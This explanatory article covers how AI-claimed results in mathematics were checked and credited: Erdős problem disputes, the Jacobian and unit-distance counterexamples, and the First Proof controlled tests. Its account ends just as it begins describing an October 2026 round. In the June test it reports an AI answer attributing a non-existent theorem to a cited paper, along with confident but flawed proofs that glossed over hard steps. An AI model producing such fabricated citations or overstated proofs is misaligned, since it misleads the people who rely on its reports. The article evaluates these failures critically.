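# AI-claimed breakthroughs in mathematics: the disputes, the checking and the credit

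## What counts as a new mathematical result, and how were results checked before AI?

Since 2025, AI companies and mathematicians have announced that AI systems solved open mathematical problems, some of them decades old. Several early claims did not hold up, but others did, including the refutation in July 2026 of the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to answer questions and work through problems. They produce mathematical arguments the same way they produce any other text, so a wrong argument can read as fluently as a right one, and somebody has to check it.

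### Theorems, proofs and referees

A theorem is a mathematical statement that somebody has proved. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but have not proved. An open problem is any precisely stated question with no known published answer, whether or not anyone has a guess. A problem can stay open in this sense for years after an answer is published, if nobody working on it has read the paper.

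A proof is a chain of reasoning that leads from accepted starting points, called axioms, to the statement being proved. David Hilbert made this definition exact about a century ago. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates his version: a proof is a list of formal statements, each of which either is an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements of the form A and "A implies B". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted an article in that form. Journals print written proofs, which use ordinary mathematical prose and leave out steps that a trained reader can supply. A formal proof comes much closer to Hilbert's idea. Its author writes it in a programming language so that a computer can check every step.

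Mathematicians usually release a paper first as a preprint, before any journal has reviewed it. They then submit it to a journal for peer review, which can take years. The editor picks referees, normally one to three specialists, who read the argument, ask the author to explain or repair whatever they cannot follow, and advise whether to publish. Referees judge interest and novelty as well as correctness, and they seldom reconstruct every line. Collas (2026) points out in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that, besides catching errors, refereeing has always helped mathematicians in a field to read a new argument, place it among older ones and learn to build on it. The pace of AI announcements has put pressure on this process. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026), the sixteen mathematicians behind the Leiden Declaration, a 2026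 statement on AI, urge their colleagues to publish in peer-reviewed outlets and warn against announcing claims before other mathematicians can evaluate them.

### True, valid, new, understood

People arguing about AI results tend to mix up four separate questions: whether the statement is true, whether the argument offered for it is valid, whether the result is new, and whether anybody understands why it holds.

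A valid proof guarantees that a statement is true, but an error in a proof doesn't settle whether the statement is true or false. The classic example is the four-colour problem. In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours always suffice to colour a flat map so that no two neighbouring countries match. The barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that they do. He supposed that some map needs a fifth colour and took the smallest such map. Every map, after a harmless simplification, contains a country with at most five neighbours. Without that country the map is smaller, so four colours suffice for the rest. If the country has two or three neighbours, a colour is free when it is put back. If it has four, they may use all four colours, but Kempe showed that swapping two colours within a connected group of countries always frees one. For five neighbours he made two swaps, and the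 proof fails because the first swap can change the group of countries on which the second depends.

In 1890, Percy Heawood found the gap in Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map. Wilson's *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* recounts that the proof had by then stood for eleven years in the *American Journal of Mathematics*. Heawood salvaged enough of it to show that five colours always suffice. Kempe's statement turned out to be true, so anyone who trusted the paper during those eleven years held a true belief based on an invalid argument.

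Whether a result is new depends on what other people have already published, so nobody can establish it by studying the proof alone. A result can also be only partly new. *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 1996) announced a new argument for a theorem that was already twenty years old. No computer check settles who deserves credit, as Collas notes.

Understanding is the hardest of the four to define, and some mathematicians regard it as the purpose of mathematics. Collas quotes William Thurston, who in 1982 won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics: "What we are producing is human understanding." A reader can follow and accept every step of a proof and still not see why the theorem had to be true.

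### Three kinds of claim

How anyone checks a claim depends on the form in which it arrives.

The easiest form to check is an explicit object, very often a counterexample. In a conjecture that Open Culture (2018) dates to 1769, Leonhard Euler proposed that for any n above 2 it takes at least n nth powers to add up to another nth power. For fifth powers, then, four should never be enough. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on Sums of Like Powers*, needed two sentences to refute him. Their computer had found that

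27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

Anyone can check Lander and Parkin's equation by hand. The four terms on the left are 14,348,907; 4,182,119,424; 16,105,100,000; and 41,615,795,893. They add up to 61,917,364,224, which is 144⁵. This check doesn't depend on how Lander and Parkin found the numbers or whether their machine was reliable. They also wrote that this is the smallest such example, which the sum doesn't show. Checking that claim requires repeating the search through all the smaller cases, which a modern laptop can do.

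AI systems have produced claims of the same kind. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller had put in its modern form in 1939. Alpöge had found it with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's language model. The conjecture concerns functions that take in several numbers and return equally many, using only addition and multiplication. From the rates of change of such a function one can compute a quantity, the Jacobian determinant. The conjecture was that if this determinant equals the same nonzero constant everywhere, then another function of the same type undoes the first. Alpöge's function turns three numbers x, y and z into these three:

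(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The point x = 0, y = 0, z = −1/4 gives −1/4, 0, 0. The point x = 1, y = −3/2, z = 13/2 gives the same values: 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, so the first line is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two lines are 0. Since two different points give the same output, the map has no inverse. The remaining step is to show that the determinant is constant, and a page of routine algebra shows that it equals −2 everywhere.

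Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reported that mathematicians had verified the result by the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, dated a day after the post. They also extended the counterexample to every dimension above three. The two-dimensional conjecture remains open. Mathematicians could therefore tell almost at once that the result was true and valid, but their understanding of it lagged behind. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, accepted that one can check the example, but told reporters that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

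Mathematicians need written proofs because most theorems cover infinitely many cases. Colouring any number of maps with four colours would not prove the four-colour theorem, for example, though a single map that needed five would refute it. Someone has to supply an argument and someone else has to read it. Readers make mistakes, as the Kempe affair shows, but some flawed proofs can be repaired. *Accepted proofs* (Granville, 2023) discusses several that mathematicians later corrected because the plan behind them was robust enough. A referee's approval therefore means that a few competent people found the argument convincing. That is good evidence, but it gets weaker as proofs grow longer and readers get more tired.

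Checking a formal proof depends much less on readers' patience. The author writes the proof in the language of a proof assistant, such as Lean, which mathematicians and AI companies use most, and a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. In HOL Light, an older proof assistant, the kernel is a few hundred lines long. Every deduction must pass through it, so a bug elsewhere in the system cannot create a false theorem. In *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) rate a formal proof in HOL Light as "more reliable by orders of magnitude" than one checked by ordinary peer review. They had spent years on such a proof and were hardly neutral, but their reasoning about the kernel is sound. People must still read the formal statement, the code that expresses what the theorem claims, to check that it means what they intended.

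### The four-colour theorem, 1976

Long before language models, mathematicians had to decide what to do with a proof too large for anyone to read. Kempe had failed to deal with the country with five neighbours, so Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois followed his plan but replaced that case with a long list of larger clusters of countries. They had to show that every map contains at least one cluster from the list, and that no cluster on the list can occur in a smallest map that needs five colours. Together, these two facts mean that no map needs five colours.

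Appel and Haken did the first part of their proof of the four colour theorem by hand, with 487 rules and some 10,000 local patterns to inspect. The second part took about 1,200 hours of computer time. They estimated that someone working forty hours a week would need about five years to check the computer's output for just one of the harder clusters. Appel's daughter Laurel checked 700 pages of the working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself. On 22 July 1976 the two men told their colleagues about the proof and sent out preprints.

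Peer review went about as well as it could have. Appel and Haken chose the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* partly so that they could suggest the referees. Frank Allaire, who had been close to a proof of his own, refereed the computer part, and Wilson writes that he did so conscientiously despite his disappointment. Jean Mayer went through the part done by hand with Appel, step by step, in Montpellier. The paper appeared in December 1977 with a list of 1,482 clusters, down from 1,936 in the preprint.

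The proof was still in doubt in 1996, when Robertson and colleagues wrote that it "has not been fully accepted". One reason was that nobody could verify the computer part by hand. They were more disturbed that the part meant for human checking was so complicated and tedious that, as far as they knew, no one had independently checked all of it. They tried to read the proof in 1993, soon gave up, and spent a year making their own, with 633 clusters and 32 rules. Their programs ran in a few hours, and they released them so that others could test them. They conceded that a computer program is much harder to verify than a written proof of the same length.

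In *Formal Proof*, Gonthier explains why running a program again is weak evidence that its result is correct. A second run can expose a faulty machine, but the most common cause of error is the programmer, whose mistake gives the same wrong answer every time. In 2000 he and his colleagues formally proved that part of the 1996 code was correct, but this left doubt about whether they had correctly stated what the code was supposed to do. Formalising the entire theorem, text and computation together, addressed that doubt. Gonthier dates the completion to 2005 (Wilson puts it in September 2004), nearly three decades after the announcement.

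None of this explained why four colours are enough. The mathematician Ian Stewart complained that the answer "appears as a kind of monstrous coincidence". Appel himself agreed that a clean and elegant proof would have been nicer.

### The Kepler conjecture, 1998 to 2017

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges, which has a density of π/√18, or about 74 per cent. False proofs of this claim had made the subject bitter. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley claimed to have a proof, and Thomas Hales published counterexamples to his argument.

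Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their own proof in August 1998, with about 300 pages of text and three separate sets of computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most respected journals, assigned it twelve referees. After four years the chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99 per cent certain of the proof but that the panel could not certify it completely. According to Plus Magazine, Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, said "We failed" of the attempt to verify everything. The referees had found no errors in the parts they checked, and a later account quoted by Hales and colleagues says they had "a strong degree of conviction of the essential correctness of this proof approach". The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission, "without complete certification from the referees".

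The journal's editors also adopted a general policy, which is still on the Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page. Referees check the human part of a computer-assisted proof in the traditional way. The computer part "may not be checked line-by-line", and the editors look instead at how the authors guarded against error, for example by repeating calculations. In effect, the journal accepted that it could publish an important theorem without anyone having checked the whole proof.

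In January 2003 Hales launched Flyspeck, a project to give a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, admits that the project grew out of frustration with the referees. It took an estimated twenty years of human work and produced about half a million lines of code. A laptop can check the main argument in about five hours, but one set of inequalities needed about 5,000 processor-hours. The Flyspeck team announced completion on 10 August 2014. The proof still depended on people at one step, because the team classified the possible counterexamples in one proof assistant, Isabelle, and translated the resulting statement by hand into another, HOL Light.

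The project confirmed that Kepler was right but not that the 1998 proof was, because the team had formalised a different proof. Hales had rebuilt the argument in a form that suited the computer, using a way of dividing up space that Christian Marchal introduced in 2007. Along the way the team corrected hundreds of small errors, and a more serious one turned up in the hardest estimate of the original. Hales and colleagues therefore decline to say that the proof in the *Annals* has been formally verified. Their own account of the formal proof then went through the usual journal process and appeared in *Forum of Mathematics, Pi* nearly three years after the computers had finished (*Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture*, 2017).

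## Why did the first claims about Erdős problems collapse, and which later ones held up?

Most of AI companies' early mathematical headlines came from problems posed by Paul Erdős. He was born in Budapest in 1913 to two mathematics teachers, as Smithsonian magazine notes. He spent his life travelling between colleagues' houses and left thousands of questions in papers and letters. He often offered prizes for solutions, from $10 to several thousand dollars. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting the questions on a website in early 2023 because he could not keep track of which had been solved. Where Erdős had been vague, Bloom picked the most sensible reading. By August 2025 the site held nearly 1,000 problems.

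When Bloom marks a problem as open, he means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025). Between January 2024 and August 2025 he changed 111 problems from open to solved, and some of those solutions were already years old.

### October 2025: ten solutions that already existed

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney had been trying out ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to search the literature. He gave it problem 339, which the site listed as open, and "it just told me there was a reference," he told Scientific American. He contacted Mark Sellke, who was on leave from a university post to work at OpenAI, and together they used the chatbot to find forgotten solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

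Sellke's public post said that the ten problems were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, dropped that qualification when he wrote, "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems," and added that all had been open for decades. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, and Bloom had not known of those papers. Weil later deleted his post, but eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reproduces it.

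In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, published a few days later, Olson (2025) accused the model of copying answers from the internet and passing them off as its own. Sawhney's account doesn't support that. He asked the chatbot for literature and it pointed him to a paper, while the false statement came from Weil.

The search was useful. Erdős wrote more than 1,000 papers, and a mathematician who settles one of his questions may not know that he asked it, or may describe it in the vocabulary of another field, where a keyword search misses it. AI tools have since helped get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly through literature search, according to a Scientific American count taken from a page started by Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles. But finding an old proof adds no new result to mathematics, and it is no evidence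 that the model could have produced the proof. In some intermediate cases, models have answered a question by combining published theorems that nobody had put together before.

People outside the companies made the same mistake. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, spent December 2025 giving GPT-5.2 batches of Erdős problems. On Christmas morning Barreto posted a proof for problem 333 and said he believed it was the first Erdős problem a language model had resolved on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in 1977. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time he had made it, and asked everyone on the site to search the literature more thoroughly.

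### Problem 124: the wrong version of the question

At the end of November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI system from the start-up Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, and it solved the problem within hours. A literature search would not have caught what went wrong in this case.

The problem starts with a few whole numbers, say 3, 4 and 7, and a list of all their powers. The question is whether every large enough whole number is a sum of different entries on the list. Erdős required that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each starting number d, add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7 they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1. The difficulty depends on whether the list includes the zeroth powers, which all equal 1. If it does, it runs 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. By a known result, Brown's criterion, every whole number is a sum of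 different entries if the list, in increasing order, begins with 1 and no entry exceeds the sum of all the earlier ones by more than 1. The condition on the fractions guarantees that the list meets this criterion, so the proof takes only a few lines. Without the 1s, the list begins at 3, so the criterion doesn't apply and the question is much harder.

The day the news came out, users of the Lean community's chat forum discussed it in a thread, *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). Before "everyone goes crazy", Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent advocate of Lean, wanted to know whether the formal statement expressed what Erdős had meant and whether the literature already contained a solution. He suspected an error in the formal statement. A few hours later, Bloom replied that the proof was correct and that the Lean code did express a question Erdős had asked in at least one place.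 But Erdős had asked two versions, a harder one in a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li and an easier one in two obscure problem collections from 1997. Aristotle had solved the easier one. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao's explanation that Erdős "omitted a key hypothesis".

So the Lean translation was faithful, and the trouble was in the original wording. Bloom wondered whether Erdős had miswritten the question in 1997, though he called this pure speculation. He also disputed that the problem had resisted mathematicians for thirty years. He had not tried it himself, only copied it onto the site and moved on. He thought it was about as hard as competition problems, which AI systems could already solve, and that some competition might well have used it. Aristotle's theorem is still valid, but the description of it as the solution of a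 long-standing open problem did not hold up.

### Problem 728: how autonomous?

Ten days after the Christmas retraction, Barreto and Price had an answer to problem 728. The problem is to find how far a + b can exceed n when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)! without remainder, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n.

As Erdős worded it, the question had trivial answers. If b equals n, for example, the two products are identical, so a can be as large as one likes. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) gives a day-by-day account. On 4 January 2026 Barreto announced a formal proof that Aristotle had written from an argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. Users of Bloom's site pointed out that the wording was vague, agreed on the version Erdős had probably intended, and classed the proof as a partial result. On 5 January Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could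 be strengthened to cover the agreed version. It replied that it could, and by 6 January Aristotle had a formal proof. Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof, and Sothanaphan, a software engineer, turned the Lean code into a written proof. ChatGPT drafted much of the text, which Sothanaphan checked by hand.

The theorem is that a + b can exceed n by any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n, even when a and b both stay below n by a fixed proportion. The proof sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, and then depends on how many times each prime divides the binomial coefficient "2m choose m". Kummer proved in the nineteenth century that a prime p divides this coefficient as many times as there are carries when m is added to itself in base p. For m = 3 the coefficient is 20, or 2 × 2 × 5, and 3 + 3 produces two carries in binary, none in base 3 and one in base 5. A number m with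 many large digits produces many carries, which gives the coefficient more than enough prime factors. The proof counts the values of m in a long interval that have too few carries for some small prime, or that lie just below a number divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. These values do not fill the interval, so at least one suitable m remains.

Sothanaphan calls the problem "fully resolved autonomously" by AI. Users thought Barreto had passed on a mathematical observation from a human, but he explained that he had not. Tao, who vouched for this on the site, wrote more cautiously in his own post that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after feedback on a first attempt. He described the solution as "in the spirit of the problem" as the site's users had reconstructed it. His wording is more accurate because, although the models produced the argument, people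 picked the problem, decided what it meant and told the model its first answer fell short. Tao also gave a mundane reason why nobody had published a solution: a sensible version of the question had existed for only a few months.

The proof's method was less new than its result. The site's users had asked the number theorist Carl Pomerance about the proof, and on 11 January he replied that he could probably get a similar result by modifying an argument from his 2015 paper. He soon did so in a short note, with a slightly stronger bound than the AI argument first gave.

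A later success, on problem 1196, was harder to explain by neglect. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Price got a solution from ChatGPT, and Tao and others joined him and Barreto in a paper about it in May 2026. Tao says in Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that specialists had worked on the problem but "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". Price says he cannot check such proofs himself and depends on mathematicians who are willing to.

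### The unit-distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a disproof of a conjecture that many good mathematicians had tried to prove. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. With unit spacing, points in a row give n − 1 such pairs and a square grid gives about 2n.

Erdős did better in 1946 by using longer distances in the grid. Two grid points are √65 apart if one is 8 steps across and 1 up from the other, or 7 across and 4 up. Counting all directions, a point well inside the grid has 16 neighbours at that distance. Shrink the grid by a factor of √65 and these become unit distances. Some larger numbers give more neighbours, but they need bigger grids, and the number of unit-distance pairs only reaches about n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant and the extra exponent tends to 0 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that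 no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for every ε above 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. He offered $300 for a proof or disproof in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500. In 1984 Spencer, Szemerédi and Trotter proved that the number cannot grow faster than n^(4/3), and nobody has lowered that exponent since.

OpenAI's model found arrangements of n points with at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1, for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed number above 0. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the argument. It treats each grid point as a complex number, a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system 5 splits into two factors, 2 + i and 2 − i. Dividing the first by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which lies at distance exactly 1 from zero. Adding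 it to any point moves that point by 1, so primes that split are a source of unit distances.

The new construction uses larger number systems, in which every number has f counterparts in the complex plane, and lets f grow without limit. One fixed prime, 101 in the rewritten version, splits into f pairs of factors. Each pair offers an independent choice, so the number of ways to build a unit step grows exponentially with f. The construction takes the numbers with a fixed denominator whose counterparts all lie inside a disc of fixed size, and plots one counterpart of each as a point in the plane. The number of points, n, is also exponential in f. With the constants chosen well, the number of unit distances exceeds n by a factor that is exponential in f, and hence at least some fixed power of n.

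This works only if number systems exist in which f grows, 101 keeps splitting completely, and the numbers do not become too sparse. Golod and Shafarevich had supplied the necessary theory decades earlier, and algebraic number theorists use it routinely. The gain in the rewritten version is very small, with δ around 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but Will Sawin of Princeton soon raised it to 0.014. Senger (2026) points out in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that a wide gap remains between this result and the upper bound of 4/3.

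Most people believed Erdős was right and tried to prove it, which helps explain why nobody had found the counterexample. Sawin adds that the obvious generalisation, which takes one larger number system and lets the disc grow, gives exactly Erdős's old bound whichever system one picks, so there was no sign that a sequence of systems would help. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly looked for a counterexample of this general kind and given up. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine co-authors, believes that the same experts would have found the counterexample if somebody had brought them together to look for one, which is plausible, though nobody had done so in eighty years.

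OpenAI says the model was general-purpose and produced the proof while being tested on a collection of Erdős problems. Outsiders have to take the company's word for this, but they can check the proof themselves. Sellke and Sawhney, who were behind the October search and by then worked at OpenAI, asked Daniel Litt of Toronto to check it because he knew the Golod–Shafarevich theory. Litt writes that he was soon convinced. He and eight other mathematicians then published their own complete proof, with comments. OpenAI had a hand in choosing its referees, as Appel and Haken did in 1976, and not all nine were referees in the strict sense. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, said he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation", but also that he lacked the background to assess it in detail. Victor Wang thought the checking went smoothly because the digested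 argument was only a few pages long, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one.

In a 2026 post on his Xena blog, *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard recalls endorsements from mathematicians "many of whom I knew and a few of whom I trusted". Machine checks followed within weeks. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line formal proof in Lean that assumes two older theorems by Golod and Shafarevich. In late June Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, completed a formal proof that assumes only the axioms of mathematics, and the repository *Erdos90* contains a Lean proof of the model's original argument.

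Bloom gives a "moderated yes" on whether mathematicians learned something from the construction. It shows that deep number theory is more relevant to such geometric questions than they had suspected, but it does not provide the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. Bloom and three colleagues have already used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, on sums and products of real numbers.

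### Testing whether a result is new

After the October and Christmas episodes, users of Bloom's site began to search the literature as part of checking a claim. For problem 728, a user called KoishiChan, who had a record of finding earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched and found none. Such a search can't prove that a result is new, because it may miss an earlier solution. Old solutions are common. When a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model over 700 problems that the site listed as open, it reported four new solutions and nine forgotten ones, and only 6.5 per cent of the 200 candidate answers it graded were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026).

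Checking a claim also needs a separate search for every place where the problem's author posed it. If the wording differs, somebody has to decide which version the author meant, and an unexpectedly short proof is a good reason to check the wording again. A formal proof does not show in what sense a problem was "unsolved". In the discussion of problem 124, Joseph Myers listed several possible meanings: a forgotten paper contains the solution, the answer follows almost immediately from a known theorem, nobody has spent time on the question, or the literal statement is easier than the intended one.

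Sometimes only specialists can say which parts of an argument are familiar. Pomerance said, when asked, that his method would also settle problem 728, which KoishiChan's search had not shown. For the unit-distance proof, the nine mathematicians traced the tower of number systems and the trick for producing unit steps to earlier papers, some of which were not cited in the model's own paper, and identified the growing degree as a new ingredient. Specialists cannot tell how close a proof comes to something in the model's training data, because the companies keep that data private. One participant in the discussion of problem 124 asked whether anybody could measure this, and nobody offered a method.

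Specialists also judge whether a problem was worth solving. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 open problems for a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. He included only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal, and he estimated that AI had previously solved three to five Erdős problems that met this standard.

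## How often do AI systems succeed when the test is controlled?

Bloom could count the notable Erdős problems that AI had solved, but not its failed attempts, because companies announce successes and seldom mention failures. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". A model that solved ten problems out of twenty could be announced in the same way as one that solved ten out of ten thousand. OpenAI did give a denominator in October 2026, when it reported that its model had solved or partly solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9 per cent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) compares this with the 45 per cent in an earlier announcement by the company.

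Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, adds that announcements often leave out how many attempts a result took, how much computing it used, how much people helped, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. Human help is hard to measure afterwards because the people running these projects are often good mathematicians who don't publish their prompts, which may contain hints about which method to try. A model can also reproduce a solution from its training data. Erdős problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle settled in January 2026, turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

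A controlled test closes these gaps in advance. The organisers choose the problems before any system sees them and report the result on every one. They use problems whose answers have never appeared online, so no model can have trained on them, and keep the answers secret until a deadline. They record everything people say to the system, or forbid people to say anything. Experts grade the answers without knowing which system wrote them.

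Suitable problems are scarce, because somebody must already have solved them without sharing the solution, and each can be used for only one test. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues estimate in *First Proof* (2026) that a typical mathematician might produce a few a year.

### First Proof, February 2026

First Proof is a project by eleven mathematicians, and its first round was closer to a trial run than a test. They published ten questions from their own research, in fields ranging from algebraic topology to numerical linear algebra. Most were lemmas, the intermediate steps of longer papers, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. The group posted encrypted answers, promised to reveal them about a week later, on 13 February, and invited anyone to try the questions with any AI system and share the full transcript.

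They had already given the best public models one attempt at many of the questions, and reported that the models struggled. The Sociable, a technology news site, reported that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, and that two held up under expert review. Litt, who later checked the unit-distance proof, had told Scientific American that he expected two or three to hold up.

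The companies did better. Experts eventually judged about five of OpenAI's answers correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on Gemini, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. But OpenAI described its run as having "limited human supervision". Tamara Kolda, one of the eleven, explains in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that this broke the terms of the experiment, which was about what AI systems can do on their own. The organisers could not verify how much help any entrant gave its system, and they did not grade the answers. Mathematicians argued about correctness on a forum instead, and Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reported that some answers were nearly impossible to vet. Five or six out of ten is therefore a rough measure of what the companies' staff could get out of their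 models in February.

### Four systems, June 2026

Tao's essay quotes one set of results that he considers properly controlled, from First Proof's second round. Four AI systems tried ten undisclosed problems, and seven of the problems received at least one passing answer. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) published the results in *First Proof Second Batch* on 10 June. Tao has a stake in them because he is a principal investigator on one of the four systems.

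This time the organisers ran everything themselves. They collected problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages, from contributors who agreed not to work for AI companies during the project. In late April the contributors tried the problems on several leading models with a half-hour limit, and the models solved none of the ten that the organisers kept. The organisers then admitted only systems that run on publicly available models, which excluded the companies' internal models. Between 28 May and 1 June they started each system on a fresh rented server, gave it the ten problems and left it to work for up to 24 hours with no further contact. OpenAI and Anthropic both donated money to the project, but the organisers were not paid from it.

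Thirty specialists graded the answers, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Each answer carried an animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, in place of its author's name. At least two specialists read each answer and rated it as essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or deserving rejection. If an answer contained an error, the revisions counted as minor if the referee judged that a competent mathematician could repair it so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair. A correct proof could not be rated lower than "minor revisions" for poor writing or missing citations.

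The top two grades counted as a pass, and 17 of the 39 answers passed (44 per cent). A server error prevented one system from submitting a tenth answer. Only three of the seven problems that Tao mentions received an essentially flawless answer, and the answers to the other four needed at least minor revisions. Three of the systems were harnesses, software that calls a model many times, splits up the work and checks the pieces.

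| System | Main model | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | $3,186 | $531 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | $4,799 | $960 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | $117 | $23 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | $1,014 | $1,014 |

The UCLA harness and plain ChatGPT passed on the same five problems, although the harness cost 41 times as much. Spending more on ProofCouncil did bring a benefit, as it passed on two problems that every other system failed. Timeouts disrupted the Momus run, according to its developers. Tao's summary that a problem cost tens to hundreds of dollars is about right for the harnesses, but ChatGPT never cost more than $16 per problem.

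Problem 3 was the easiest to state. Some people hold shares that add up to 1, and each person turns up independently with probability p. For which p is the chance that at least a fraction p of the shares turns up always at least p? This inequality fails for p = 0.4, because if three people hold a third each, at least two must turn up, and the chance of that is only 0.352. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, could prove the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a conjecture from another part of combinatorics. ProofCouncil missed the connection but proved the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for a further family that the referees thought was new. It also showed that the inequality fails for all other p between 1/3 and 1. The referees passed ProofCouncil's answer, even though neither it nor the contributors had settled the question for every p. ChatGPT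 and the UCLA harness appeared to answer more of the question, but the referees rejected both because they relied on lemmas that were not in the papers they cited.

The time contributors had spent on a problem was a poor predictor of how well the systems would do. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months on a problem about lattices, and ChatGPT produced an essentially flawless proof for $11. Larry Guth had needed about two weeks, part-time, for a geometry problem on which no system made substantial progress, though ProofCouncil spent $951 on it. ChatGPT's answer to Guth's problem quoted a theorem that was practically the statement to be proved and attributed it to one of his papers, which contains no such theorem.

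Across the ten problems, the referees repeatedly found that the answers explained routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest step only briefly, sometimes with a remark that it followed from "standard arguments". Readers therefore have to check that step most carefully, even though the text gives them little explanation to work from.

Nature called this the first test to combine research-level questions, problems that were not in the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. But it had only ten problems. Even for a random sample of that size, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate of about 20 to 80 per cent, and this sample was not random, because the organisers had tried to exclude problems that a standard method or a literature search would solve.

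### Five systems, October 2026

The third round, four months later, used new problems with proofs of up to twelve pages. First Proof (2026) tested five systems between 2 and 5 October and published the results on 14 October. Thirty reviewers scored correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work separately. Wrong answers now lost points, so a system that could not solve a problem scored better by submitting nothing.

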